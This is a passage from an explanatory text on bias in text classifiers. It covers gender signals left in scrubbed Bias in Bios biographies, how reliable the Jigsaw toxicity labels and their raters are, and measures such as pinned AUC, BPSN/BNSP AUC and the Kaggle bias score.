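If scrubbed biographies of women and men in the same occupation were statistically identical, any classifier applied to them would have the same TPR for both. The gaps that remain after scrubbing are therefore a sign that the texts still differ by gender.

That is also why De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender from the scrubbed text. They trained classifiers on 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of the 21 occupations that had enough of both. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%. Cheng and colleagues got 68% accuracy with averaged embeddings, after weighting women and men equally within each occupation.

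More recent results look much higher. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) predicted gender from scrubbed biographies with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy, depending on which of nine kinds of embedding they used. An OpenAI embedding model did best. They used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs whose biographies come from Bias in Bios (*Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, 2023).

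These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. FairCVdb has equal numbers of women and men in each of four sectors, but not in each occupation. Its health-care sector combines nurses, physicians and surgeons, so a classifier can do better than chance just by guessing that the nurses are women. The lowest of the nine results, 74.5%, came from averaged fastText embeddings, the same type that gave Cheng and colleagues 68%. About half of the rise from 68% to 80% may be due to the mix of occupations and the different classifier, and the other half to better embeddings. Scrubbing may hide gender somewhat less well from a newer model than from those of 2019.

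De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for the remaining gender clues in the attention weights of the network that predicted gender. They summed each word's weights across the test biographies. In repeated runs, the same five words had the highest totals, among them "women" and "husband".

A word can reveal gender without influencing the predicted occupation, so De-Arteaga and colleagues then compared the two recurrent networks that predict occupations. For every occupation, the network trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more attention than the network trained on full text did. Attention to the other four words shifted similarly, though the shift was smaller for "husband" than for "women". De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses such words as proxies for gender when the pronouns are missing. It may do so to distinguish similar occupations with different gender balances, such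 as physician and surgeon.

Attention weights are only indirect evidence for this. They are always positive, so they can't show whether "women" made "surgeon" more or less likely. The network also gave weight to "women" in occupations it recognised about equally well for both genders, so attention to gender doesn't always produce a gap.

When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave unscrubbed biographies to the network trained on scrubbed text, it gave a large attention weight to "she", a word absent from its training data. They attribute this to the embeddings, in which "she" is close to other words the network had learned to use. An employer who scrubs only the training data could still get a classifier that responds to pronouns.

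### Self-presentation or specialisation

De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether the scrubbed biographies differ because women and men describe the same work differently or because they do different work within the same occupation. If more of the female surgeons operated on breast cancer and more of the male surgeons operated on spines, their biographies would differ even if everyone wrote in the same style.

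It matters which explanation is correct because they differ in whether the classifier is using relevant information. Writing modestly has no bearing on whether someone is a surgeon, so a classifier that fails to identify her as one for that reason penalises her for a gendered habit. But her specialty is part of her job, and an employer looking for a spinal surgeon has good reason to consider it.

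*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers terms for this distinction. When gender affects a decision through another variable, that variable is a resolving variable if people accept its influence as legitimate, and a proxy if they find its influence worrying. On this view, a TPR gap that arises entirely from specialty could be acceptable, while an equally large gap that arises from writing style would be discrimination. The TPR gap doesn't distinguish between these cases. Which label a variable deserves is a moral judgement, so data can't determine it.

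Cheng and colleagues made some progress on separating job content from style. They counted a word as relevant to an occupation if it was more common than usual in both women's and men's biographies, each compared with biographies of the same gender in other occupations. "Computer" would be relevant to software engineers, even though it appears more often in men's biographies overall. About 40% of words were irrelevant to any given occupation. A classifier using only these words could predict gender with an average accuracy of 61%, so the differences between men's and women's biographies do not seem to be purely a matter of job content.

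They then tested whether such differences affect whose occupation the classifiers recognise. Within each occupation, they looked only at the women and measured whether the classifiers gave the true occupation a higher or lower probability when the biography was more typically feminine. In male-dominated occupations, more feminine biographies tended to get lower probabilities. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between this effect and the share of women was 0.80 for bag of words, 0.85 for averaged embeddings and 0.46 for BERT. When they judged femininity by the irrelevant words alone, the correlations fell to 0.52, 0.60 and −0.04.

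Style therefore seems to explain part of the bias in the two older kinds of classifier, but there is no sign that it does so in BERT. The result for the older classifiers needs some caution because the test can misclassify specialisation as style. If almost only women practise a specialty, its vocabulary would not be unusually common among the men in the occupation, so the test would count those words as irrelevant.

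Proving that specialisation caused a gap would not be enough to excuse it. Hellman points out in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that past injustice can produce real differences in people's skills and careers, and that decisions based on accurate data about those differences can compound the injustice. If senior surgeons once steered women away from spinal surgery, a classifier that accurately registers the result still carries the disadvantage forward. The classifier's task is also to recognise all surgeons, including a woman who operates on breast cancer. If it misses her because few surgeons in its training data do that work, it has made a mistake, whatever her reason for choosing the specialty.

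## What is in the Jigsaw dataset, and how reliable are its toxicity labels?

The Jigsaw dataset consists of comments that readers posted under news articles between 2015 and 2017. Paid raters later labelled all the comments for toxicity and about a quarter for the groups they mention. Toxicity is a judgement on which reasonable people differ, whereas the labels in Bias in Bios come from job titles and pronouns that anyone can check in the text. Most Jigsaw comments had only four raters, so a single vote often decides the label, and raters' identities and attitudes affect how they vote.

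### From a comment platform to a dataset

Civil Comments was a company that ran comment sections for news sites and tried to make them more polite by having readers review one another's comments. According to Nieman Lab, before posting a comment, readers had to rate two random comments from elsewhere on the site for quality and civility, say whether they contained harassment, abuse or personal attacks, and then say whether their own comment was civil. These reviews are separate from the toxicity labels, which paid raters added later.

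The National Catholic Reporter was one client of Civil Comments. Its editors told readers that the system had worked better for them than any alternative but would disappear after 1 December. Coral's *Civil Comments*, an entry in a Vox Media guide to online communities, dates the closure to December 2017. Civil Research Data (2018) posted the comments online on 22 November 2018 for research into toxicity, bias and harassment.

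The comments were posted under news articles, where people argue about politics, religion and crime. Some of the material about gay people probably comes from disputes about church teaching. People who have just rated the civility of two strangers' comments may also write more politely than they would on an open social network. A classifier that does well on these comments could therefore do worse on tweets or gaming chat.

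Jigsaw used about two million of the comments in a public competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. VentureBeat reported that the contest began in April 2019 and challenged entrants to recognise toxicity while minimising bias related to mentions of identity. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 training comments and two test sets of 97,320 each, so the usual figure of 1.8 million covers only the training set.

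The first release had identity labels for roughly 250,000 comments, compared with about 450,000 in the paper by Borkan and colleagues. A later release added the individual votes of almost 9,000 raters.

### What the raters had to decide

Raters labeled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The instructions defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion. Applying this definition means predicting other people's reactions, so a rater who was not offended might still choose "Toxic", while another might judge only by their own reaction.

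Raters also marked subtypes of toxicity. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a later study that used the same form, defines them. An identity attack is a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity, and an insult is an inflammatory or negative comment about a person or group. Profanity is swearing or other obscene language, and a threat expresses an intention to hurt someone. The released data also has a column for sexually explicit comments. Borkan and colleagues did not use the subtypes in their analysis.

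A comment's toxicity score is the share of its raters who chose "Toxic" or "Very Toxic". If seven out of ten did, the score is 0.7. Choosing "Hard to Say" has the same effect on the score as choosing "Not Toxic". Researchers usually label a comment toxic if its score is at least 0.5, so a tie counts as toxic.

Four is the best estimate of how many raters a typical comment had, although sources disagree. VentureBeat reports three to ten raters per comment, and thousands for a few comments that Jigsaw used to improve accuracy. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021), in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, write that every comment had ten, but one of their own examples has a score of 36.6%, and ten votes can only produce multiples of 10%. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, report that 66% of the 1.25 million comments they used had four raters and some had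 many more.

### The identity labels

For identity, raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and ticked every option that applied.

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female, transgender, other |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual, homosexual, bisexual, other |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, white, Latino/Latina/Latinx, other |
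| Disability | Physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other |

The published list of options omits "Asian", probably by mistake, since the released data has an "Asian" column and Borkan and colleagues report results for it.

Human raters can recognise a group even when a comment describes it without naming it. Borkan and colleagues give the examples "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god", which a search for the words "gay" and "atheist" would miss.

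Most comments mention no identity group, so paying people to check all 1.8 million would have wasted money. Borkan and colleagues instead trained models on earlier rounds of identity labelling and used them to pick out some of the comments likely to mention a group. The 450,000 comments labelled for identity are therefore not a random sample. They mention these groups more often than the full dataset does, and they may favour the kinds of mention that the models could recognise. The other 1.35 million comments have no identity labels, but some of them surely mention groups such as women or Muslims.

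### Toxicity rates by group

Counts from Borkan and colleagues show that comments mentioning certain groups are much more likely to be labeled toxic than comments in general.

| Group mentioned | Comments | Labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.4% |

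These rates describe what people write about a group, not how its members behave. Few people attack others for being straight. The rate for "heterosexual" is probably high because people mostly mention heterosexuality in arguments about sexuality, where gay people also come up.

A classifier can learn a false rule from such rates, as early classifiers did from the Wikipedia comments. The odds of a toxic label are 8 to 92 (0.087) across all comments and 28.4 to 71.6 (0.40) for comments that mention homosexuality, which is about 4.6 times as high. A classifier that adds up evidence word by word could learn to multiply the odds of toxicity by 4.6 whenever a comment mentions gay people.

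Suppose the other words in a slightly irritable comment suggest a 20% chance of toxicity, or odds of 0.25. A mention of gay people raises the odds to 1.14, a probability of 53%. A site that deletes comments scoring above 50% would delete this one but keep an equally irritable comment that doesn't mention gay people.

The rule is false because mentioning gay people does not make a comment rude, and about 7,900 of the 10,997 comments in that row are harmless. It still helps the classifier during training because it moves scores in the right direction on average. A classifier that could detect every insult directly would gain nothing from the rule, which matters most for text that is hard for the classifier to label.

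These rates have several possible causes. People attack gay and transgender people online, and that alone would raise the rates. Raters may also be quicker to see toxicity in a harmless comment when it touches on sexuality, and the preselection may have brought in an unusual mix of comments. The table doesn't show how much each cause contributes. Rater bias would be especially damaging to a test of bias, because a classifier that copied the raters would look fair.

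### What one vote can change

With four raters, a comment can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If two raters call it toxic, it scores 0.5 and is labeled toxic. If one of those two had answered "Hard to Say" instead, it would score 0.25 and be labeled non-toxic. So changing one vote could reverse the label of any comment with one or two toxic votes.

The table shows how likely a comment is to get the toxic label, given the share of all potential raters who would call it toxic. The calculation assumes that raters are drawn at random and vote independently.

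| Share of people who would call it toxic | Chance of toxic label, 4 raters | Chance of toxic label, 10 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 18% | 3% |
| 30% | 35% | 15% |
| 40% | 52% | 37% |
| 60% | 82% | 83% |

A comment that 40% of people find toxic should be labeled non-toxic by majority opinion, but four raters will label it toxic slightly more than half the time, because a two-two tie counts as toxic. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by more than eleven to one, so even a small share of them mislabeled as toxic makes up a noticeable part of the toxic class.

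Researchers can avoid some of this by training on the score instead of the label, so that a comment with two toxic votes out of four counts as borderline. The problem remains when they evaluate the classifier with metrics that require yes-or-no labels, such as accuracy and AUC.

### Does it matter who the raters are?

If people from different groups see the same comment differently, its toxicity label depends on whom Jigsaw hired to rate it. Collecting more votes would fix only random disagreement among raters. *Bias Discovery within Human Raters* (2022) used the individual votes to look for biased rating on sensitive topics, but the dataset doesn't include the raters' race, sexuality or politics.

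Goyal and colleagues, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, hired new raters for 25,500 comments from the Jigsaw dataset. They chose 8,500 that mention African Americans, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mention neither. One pool of raters identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. All the raters were Americans aged 18 to 35. Each comment got five ratings from each pool, for a total of 382,500.

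The average toxicity rating of the African American pool differed from the control pool's by at least one step on the four-step scale for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did for 12.5%. Ratings of profanity and threats differed this much for under 1% of comments.

The 12% is hard to interpret because two pools of five people from the same population would also differ by chance. If individual ratings of a comment typically vary by one step around their average, chance would produce a difference of a full step or more about 11% of the time. Raters surely disagree less than that on most comments, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 12%. The study had no second control pool to measure how much chance contributed.

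On average, the odds of giving a more toxic rating were only about 4.5% higher for LGBTQ raters than for the control pool, and African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool. For identity attacks, the odds were about 10% higher for LGBTQ raters and 6% higher for African American raters.

Averages obscure disagreements that run in opposite directions. Four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour. All five LGBTQ raters marked it as toxic, and no control rater did. A third remarked, with a "Jus' sayin'", that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white. Every African American rater marked it as toxic, and no control rater did. Goyal and colleagues picked these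 examples from the comments with the greatest disagreement, so they are not typical, but they show that control raters could both mark sympathetic remarks as toxic and fail to mark hostile ones.

The recruitment may have made the pools more alike than the groups they came from. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of the screening questions, and the hiring company then chose those with the highest accuracy. The questions left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but the test still favoured people who shared the researchers' general idea of toxicity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found a far larger difference: LGBTQ+ respondents had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, with other factors held constant. The two studies used different comments, so the screening may not fully explain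 the gap between their results.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's ratings. On the Civil Comments test data, the classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's ratings did worst, with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.903 for the control pool's classifier and 0.914 for the African American pool's. On HateCheck, a separate set of sentences for testing hate-speech detectors, the same classifier did best, with 0.792 compared with 0.746 and 0.709 for the other two. Which training labels look better therefore depends partly on who labelled the test data, and the researchers conclude that a benchmark's raters in effect decide which models count as the best.

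### Attitudes and group membership

People of the same race can hold very different views about racism. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured those views directly. In its first study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs, including those on a standard psychological scale for racist attitudes.

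Participants who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53), and conservatives rated them as less racist than liberals did (−0.44). The raters' race mattered much less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants gave these posts an average of 3.85 and white participants 3.59. A racially representative pool of raters could therefore still have a skewed mix of opinions.

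The first study used only fifteen posts, which the researchers chose as clear examples. In a second study, closer to ordinary data labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower toxicity ratings. Across the two studies, these raters and conservative raters were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Raters with more racist beliefs would thus add two kinds of error to a dataset, by overlooking attacks on Black people and by flagging harmless posts in a dialect that many Black people use.

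A more recent study, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), covers more groups. It collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts from 828 Americans. Each post concerned one of eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people, and three members of the group and three non-members rated it. The two sets of raters gave different labels to 27.5% of the posts.

Raters outside the group a post discussed called posts toxic more often overall than raters in the group did, especially posts about women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. But for posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. If the Jigsaw dataset's raters behaved like these outsiders, some harmless comments about gay people are labeled toxic.

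The 27.5% figure probably overstates the problem for news comments. The original posts were machine-written statements about minorities from an earlier dataset, and most of the 6,822 also had an invented conversation around them. Raters judged whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, a narrower question than Jigsaw's. Agreement among all the raters was modest, between 0.30 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only three people on each side, a fair number of the disputed posts would have split any set of raters.

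These studies suggest that rater identity only slightly affects the overall rate at which Jigsaw comments are labeled toxic, at least among screened raters. But it can determine the label of a comment about the rater's own group, and tests of unintended bias depend on those comments.

### Comments without their conversation

Raters saw each comment alone, even when it replied to another. Yue and Vance rebuilt the reply threads and found that 980,520 comments, more than half of the training set, were replies.

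The missing comment can change what a reply means. Xenos and colleagues give the example of "Keep the hell out", which sounds rude unless the reader knows that it answers a question about a film's title. In another of their examples, which concerns identity, one commenter wrote that "they" had destroyed the environment in their own country and were now coming here to do the same. Another commenter replied by asking whether all Chinese people looked alike to the writer and accusing the writer of bigotry. Of the raters who saw only the reply, 70% called it toxic, but none of those who saw both comments did.

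Xenos and colleagues measured how common such cases are by having five new raters judge each of 10,000 comments with the previous comment visible. The toxicity score fell for 24.2% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. When the scores were converted to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of comments kept the same label.

Part of the change in the scores comes from the different numbers of raters. One toxic vote out of four gives 0.25 and one out of five gives 0.20, so the score falls even if context makes no difference to anyone. The yes-or-no figure is more informative. It shows that 5.3% of labels changed, which is considerable when only about 8% of comments in the full dataset are toxic. Some labels would have changed anyway because different people were voting, and the study did not include new raters who saw the comments without context. The 5.3% is therefore an upper estimate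 of the effect of context, at least for the single preceding comment.

### Writers, dialects and small groups

The identity labels record only which groups a comment mentions, and the dataset does not record who wrote it. Even careful users can overlook this. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) used 448,000 of the comments in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* to show how a classifier's errors can distort social research, but they describe the identity labels as showing whether a comment discloses aspects of personal identity such as race.

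Their main finding still holds despite the misreading if it is restated in terms of mentions. They compared the dataset's labels with scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. Perspective was right for 92% of the comments, but it was more likely to wrongly classify a comment as toxic if raters had labelled it for race or ethnicity. The correlation was weak, at 0.12, but it was enough to change the results of a statistical analysis of how toxicity relates to the number of likes.

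The identity labels are no better at revealing bias against African American English, since a comment in that dialect doesn't necessarily mention Black people. The toxicity labels may even contribute to this bias if the original raters reacted to the dialect as some raters did in the study by Sap and colleagues.

Some groups have labels but too few comments for precise results. In a test set of 97,320 comments with the same proportions as the training data, about 70 would mention heterosexuality, and about 16 of those would be toxic. If a classifier caught 80% of the 16, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points. Borkan and colleagues reported results only for groups with more than 100 short comments (under 100 characters). Their results therefore exclude Hindus, Buddhists and people with physical disabilities, although raters could mark comments as mentioning any of these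 groups.

Leaving out groups that are mentioned in few comments is statistically sensible, since an unreliable estimate could mislead more than no estimate. But a classifier has also had few chances to learn about these groups, so a good result on the remaining groups gives little reason to expect that it treats the omitted ones fairly.

### The assumption of reliable labels

Borkan and colleagues concede that their assumption of reliable labels does not hold in every use. They offer two ways to reduce the problem: many ratings per comment and a second test set whose labels are correct by construction.

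The first reply is only partly convincing. Four ratings are better than one, but the earlier table shows how often four people can miss the majority view. Adding raters also reduces only the error from random disagreement. If 60% of potential raters misread a sympathetic comment about gay people as an attack, four raters will label it toxic 82% of the time, and a thousand will almost always do so.

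The second test set gives stronger evidence that the classifiers themselves are biased. It contains 77,000 short sentences that a program built from templates, using 50 identity terms such as "lesbian" and "european". Half the sentences are clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, whichever term they contain, so the labels do not depend on anyone's opinion of a group. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier on these sentences and on the real comments. The terms with the worst results in the sentences matched the groups with the worst results in the comments. Biased raters cannot have produced the pattern in the artificial sentences, so at least part of the bias measured on real comments comes from the classifiers.

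The templates' labels are reliable because the sentences are simple. Results varied more between groups on the real comments, which Borkan and colleagues note are more nuanced and possibly noisier. The templates cannot show which of these explains the extra variation, because their correct labels are obvious. They also cannot test a classifier on sarcasm about bigotry or on insults that only their targets recognise, which are the cases where raters disagree about the right label.

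## How is unintended bias in toxicity scores measured?

A toxicity classifier can treat a group unfairly by scoring harmless comments about the group too high or toxic ones too low. Researchers at Jigsaw first measured this on artificial sentences that differ only in the identity word, and later on real comments. Their early measure, pinned AUC, turned out to depend on how many of the comments about a group are toxic. In 2019 they replaced it with five other measures, three of which were part of the score for the Kaggle competition.

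### Template sentences

Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates with a gap for an identity term. Some, such as "I am …", are harmless whichever term fills the gap, and others, such as "I hate all …", are toxic. Every term goes into the same templates, so if a classifier gives "I am gay" a higher toxicity score than "I am Canadian", the identity term must cause the difference.

They tested a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. To reduce bias, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. For each of the worst-affected terms, they added enough passages to lower the term's share of toxic uses to the dataset average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths because toxic comments tend to be short. They did not label each passage, but a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were harmless.

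More training text might help a classifier whatever the text contains, so Dixon and colleagues also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times. To compare error rates, they set a threshold for each classifier, calculated the false positive rate (FPR) for each term, and added up the differences from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = |FPR − FPR(term 1)| + |FPR − FPR(term 2)| + …

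| | Original | Random text added | Balancing text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| The same sum for false negative rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The balancing text cut the false positive figure by 29% and hardly affected performance on ordinary comments. The random text didn't help. The sums are too large for a single classifier, since 50 differences of at most 1 cannot add up to 74. They are probably totals over the ten training runs. If so, the balancing text reduced the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate from about 15 percentage points to about 11, which is still large.

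Both the test and the remedy depend on a list of words that somebody has to write in advance. Dixon and colleagues hoped to remove that step and to deal better with words like "white" and "black", which have many uses unrelated to race.

### The rise and fall of pinned AUC

Unlike error rates, AUC does not depend on the threshold, but calculating it separately for each group can miss an obvious bias. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Toxic comments still tend to score above harmless ones within each of the three groups, and each group's AUC is 0.93. The AUC for all the comments together falls to 0.79, which reveals a problem but does not identify the affected group.

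Pinned AUC was meant to identify which group a model is biased against. It is the AUC on a mixture of two equally large samples, one of comments about the group and one from the whole test set. In the example, pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short".

The same researchers then reported a serious flaw in pinned AUC in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template set and retested an early Perspective classifier. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, suggesting less bias even though the classifier had not changed.

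Pinned AUC went up because the deletion changed the mix of comment pairs that it compares. Each pair has one toxic comment and one harmless one, and either can come from the group or from the general sample, which makes four kinds of pair. Pinned AUC is an average of the AUCs for the four kinds, weighted by how many pairs of each kind there are. In the original template set, each kind has a weight of 25%. The deletion reduced the weight of pairs that match a harmless "gay" sentence with a toxic sentence from the general sample to about 17%. The classifier did worst on those pairs, so the average rose.

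Template sets can have equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences for every term, but real comments are not balanced this way. In the Jigsaw dataset, 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men and 8% of all comments. At those rates, the pairs that reveal false positives would have a weight of just under 10% in the pinned AUC for gay people and about 17% in the pinned AUC for men. The measure would therefore be less sensitive to false positives for the group that attracts more abuse, which is the opposite of what a bias test should do. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) still presents pinned AUC as a way to rank groups by bias.

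### Five measures instead of one

Borkan and colleagues divide comments into a subgroup, which contains those that mention a given identity, and a background, which contains the rest. They calculate three AUCs, each for a different pairing of toxic and harmless comments from these sets. Each AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment from one set scores higher than a random harmless comment from the same set or the other one.

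| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

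A low BPSN AUC means that false positives are likely for the group, and a low BNSP AUC means that false negatives are likely. Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC do not change just because a group has a larger share of toxic comments, but pinned AUC does.

Here is an invented example with sixteen comments.

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.4 |
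| Subgroup | 0.82, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.65, 0.75 |

The BPSN AUC compares the toxic background comments with the harmless subgroup comments. The harmless comments with scores of 0.1 and 0.3 are below all four toxic ones, which gives eight pairs in the right order. The one with a score of 0.65 is below three of the toxic comments, and the one with 0.75 is below two. In total, 13 of 16 pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.81. The subgroup AUC is 1.0 because every toxic comment about the group scores above every harmless comment about it. The BNSP AUC is also 1.0.

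A subgroup AUC of 1.0 with a BPSN AUC of 0.81 means that the classifier perfectly separates toxic from harmless comments about the group, but scores comments about the group too high compared with other comments. No single threshold works for both the group and the background. A threshold of 0.5 makes no errors on the background comments but would flag two of the four harmless comments about the group, while a threshold of 0.78 makes no errors on comments about the group but would miss two of the four toxic background comments.

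The other two measures, the average equality gaps, compare comments that have the same label:

Positive average equality gap = ½ − Pr(toxic background comment scores higher than toxic subgroup comment)

The negative average equality gap is the same calculation for harmless comments. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5. A gap of zero means that neither set tends to score higher, and a positive gap means that the subgroup does. In the example, the background comment scores higher in 2 of the 16 toxic pairs and 4 of the 16 harmless pairs, so the gaps are 0.375 and 0.25.

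The positive gap can also be read as the difference between the two sets' true positive rates, averaged over all thresholds. The paper's formula for this version has the opposite sign, but its results follow the definition above. If a classifier satisfies equality of opportunity at every threshold, the gap is zero. However, the gap can also be zero when the classifier does not, because a higher rate for the subgroup at some thresholds can cancel out a lower rate at others.

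Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of bias to see which measures would respond.

| Subgroup scores, compared with background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic and harmless closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
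| More spread out, same average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first row, only the equality gaps show a clear bias. The large gap of 0.42 reflects only how often one set outscores the other, not by how much, so a tiny shift can produce a large gap when most scores lie very close together. Borkan and colleagues therefore treat differences between groups in AUC as a likely sign of a problem and differences in the equality gaps as a possible one. None of the five measures detects the difference in the last row, where the group's scores differ only in being more variable.

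### Two versions of Perspective

Jigsaw's Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026, was the first real test of the new measures. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw gives examples of the original problem in the slides *Conversation—AI*. A naively trained classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.82 to an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting that day, and 0.46 to a plain definition of "Muslim".

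Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier with the sixth, which Jigsaw built using the balancing remedy. These are some of the results on the template sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative gap, version 1 | Negative gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
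| Lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

In version 1, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than chance. Harmless sentences containing the word usually scored higher than toxic sentences without it. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so comparing only sentences that contain the word would have revealed almost no problem.

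The BPSN AUCs improved greatly, but the equality gaps did not. In version 6, a harmless sentence containing "gay" still scored higher than a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time. The BPSN AUCs improved because the difference in scores had become small enough that fewer harmless sentences scored higher than toxic ones.

On real comments, the improvement was mostly in those under 100 characters. In version 1, the scores of short harmless comments about homosexuality overlapped almost completely with those of toxic comments, and in version 6 the harmless comments scored lower. Taken together, comments of all lengths showed little change. Vasserman's slides describe the results on real data as mixed.

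This pattern matches how Jigsaw applied the remedy, adding most of the balancing text at short lengths, where the imbalance was worst. Scores did not improve for short comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no balancing text. But this comparison lacks a control like the earlier one with random text, so other changes between the two versions may have contributed. The template results probably also overstate the remedy's benefit, because the same researchers chose the words for both the templates and the balancing text.

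### The Kaggle score

Three AUCs for each of many groups give a detailed picture but do not say which of two classifiers is better overall. The Kaggle competition needed a ranking, so it combined the AUCs into one number. It used nine groups: men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. For each of the three measures, it took a generalised mean of the nine AUCs, m(1) to m(9):

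M = ( [m(1)⁻⁵ + m(2)⁻⁵ + … + m(9)⁻⁵] / 9 )^(−1/5)

Score = ¼ × (overall AUC + M for subgroup AUC + M for BPSN AUC + M for BNSP AUC)

The power of −5 gives low values extra influence. Suppose eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.80. The plain mean is 0.933, but M is 0.924. Raising the worst group from 0.80 to 0.85 would add about 0.011 to M, while raising one of the others from 0.95 to 1.00 would add only 0.004. Contestants therefore gained most by improving the score of the group with the lowest AUC.

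But the score still rewards high performance more than equal performance. If all nine groups have an AUC of 0.94, M is 0.94. If eight have 0.96 and one has 0.86, M is 0.945. The second classifier scores higher despite having more unintended bias, since it performs much worse on one group than on the others.

*Unintended-Bias-in-Toxicity-Classification* (johanmodin, 2019) reports that the contest drew 3,165 teams and that its own entry came 1,056th. CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) lists fourth place at 0.947, so the winning score was at least that high. The entry in 1,034th place scored 0.934, only 0.013 less than fourth place.

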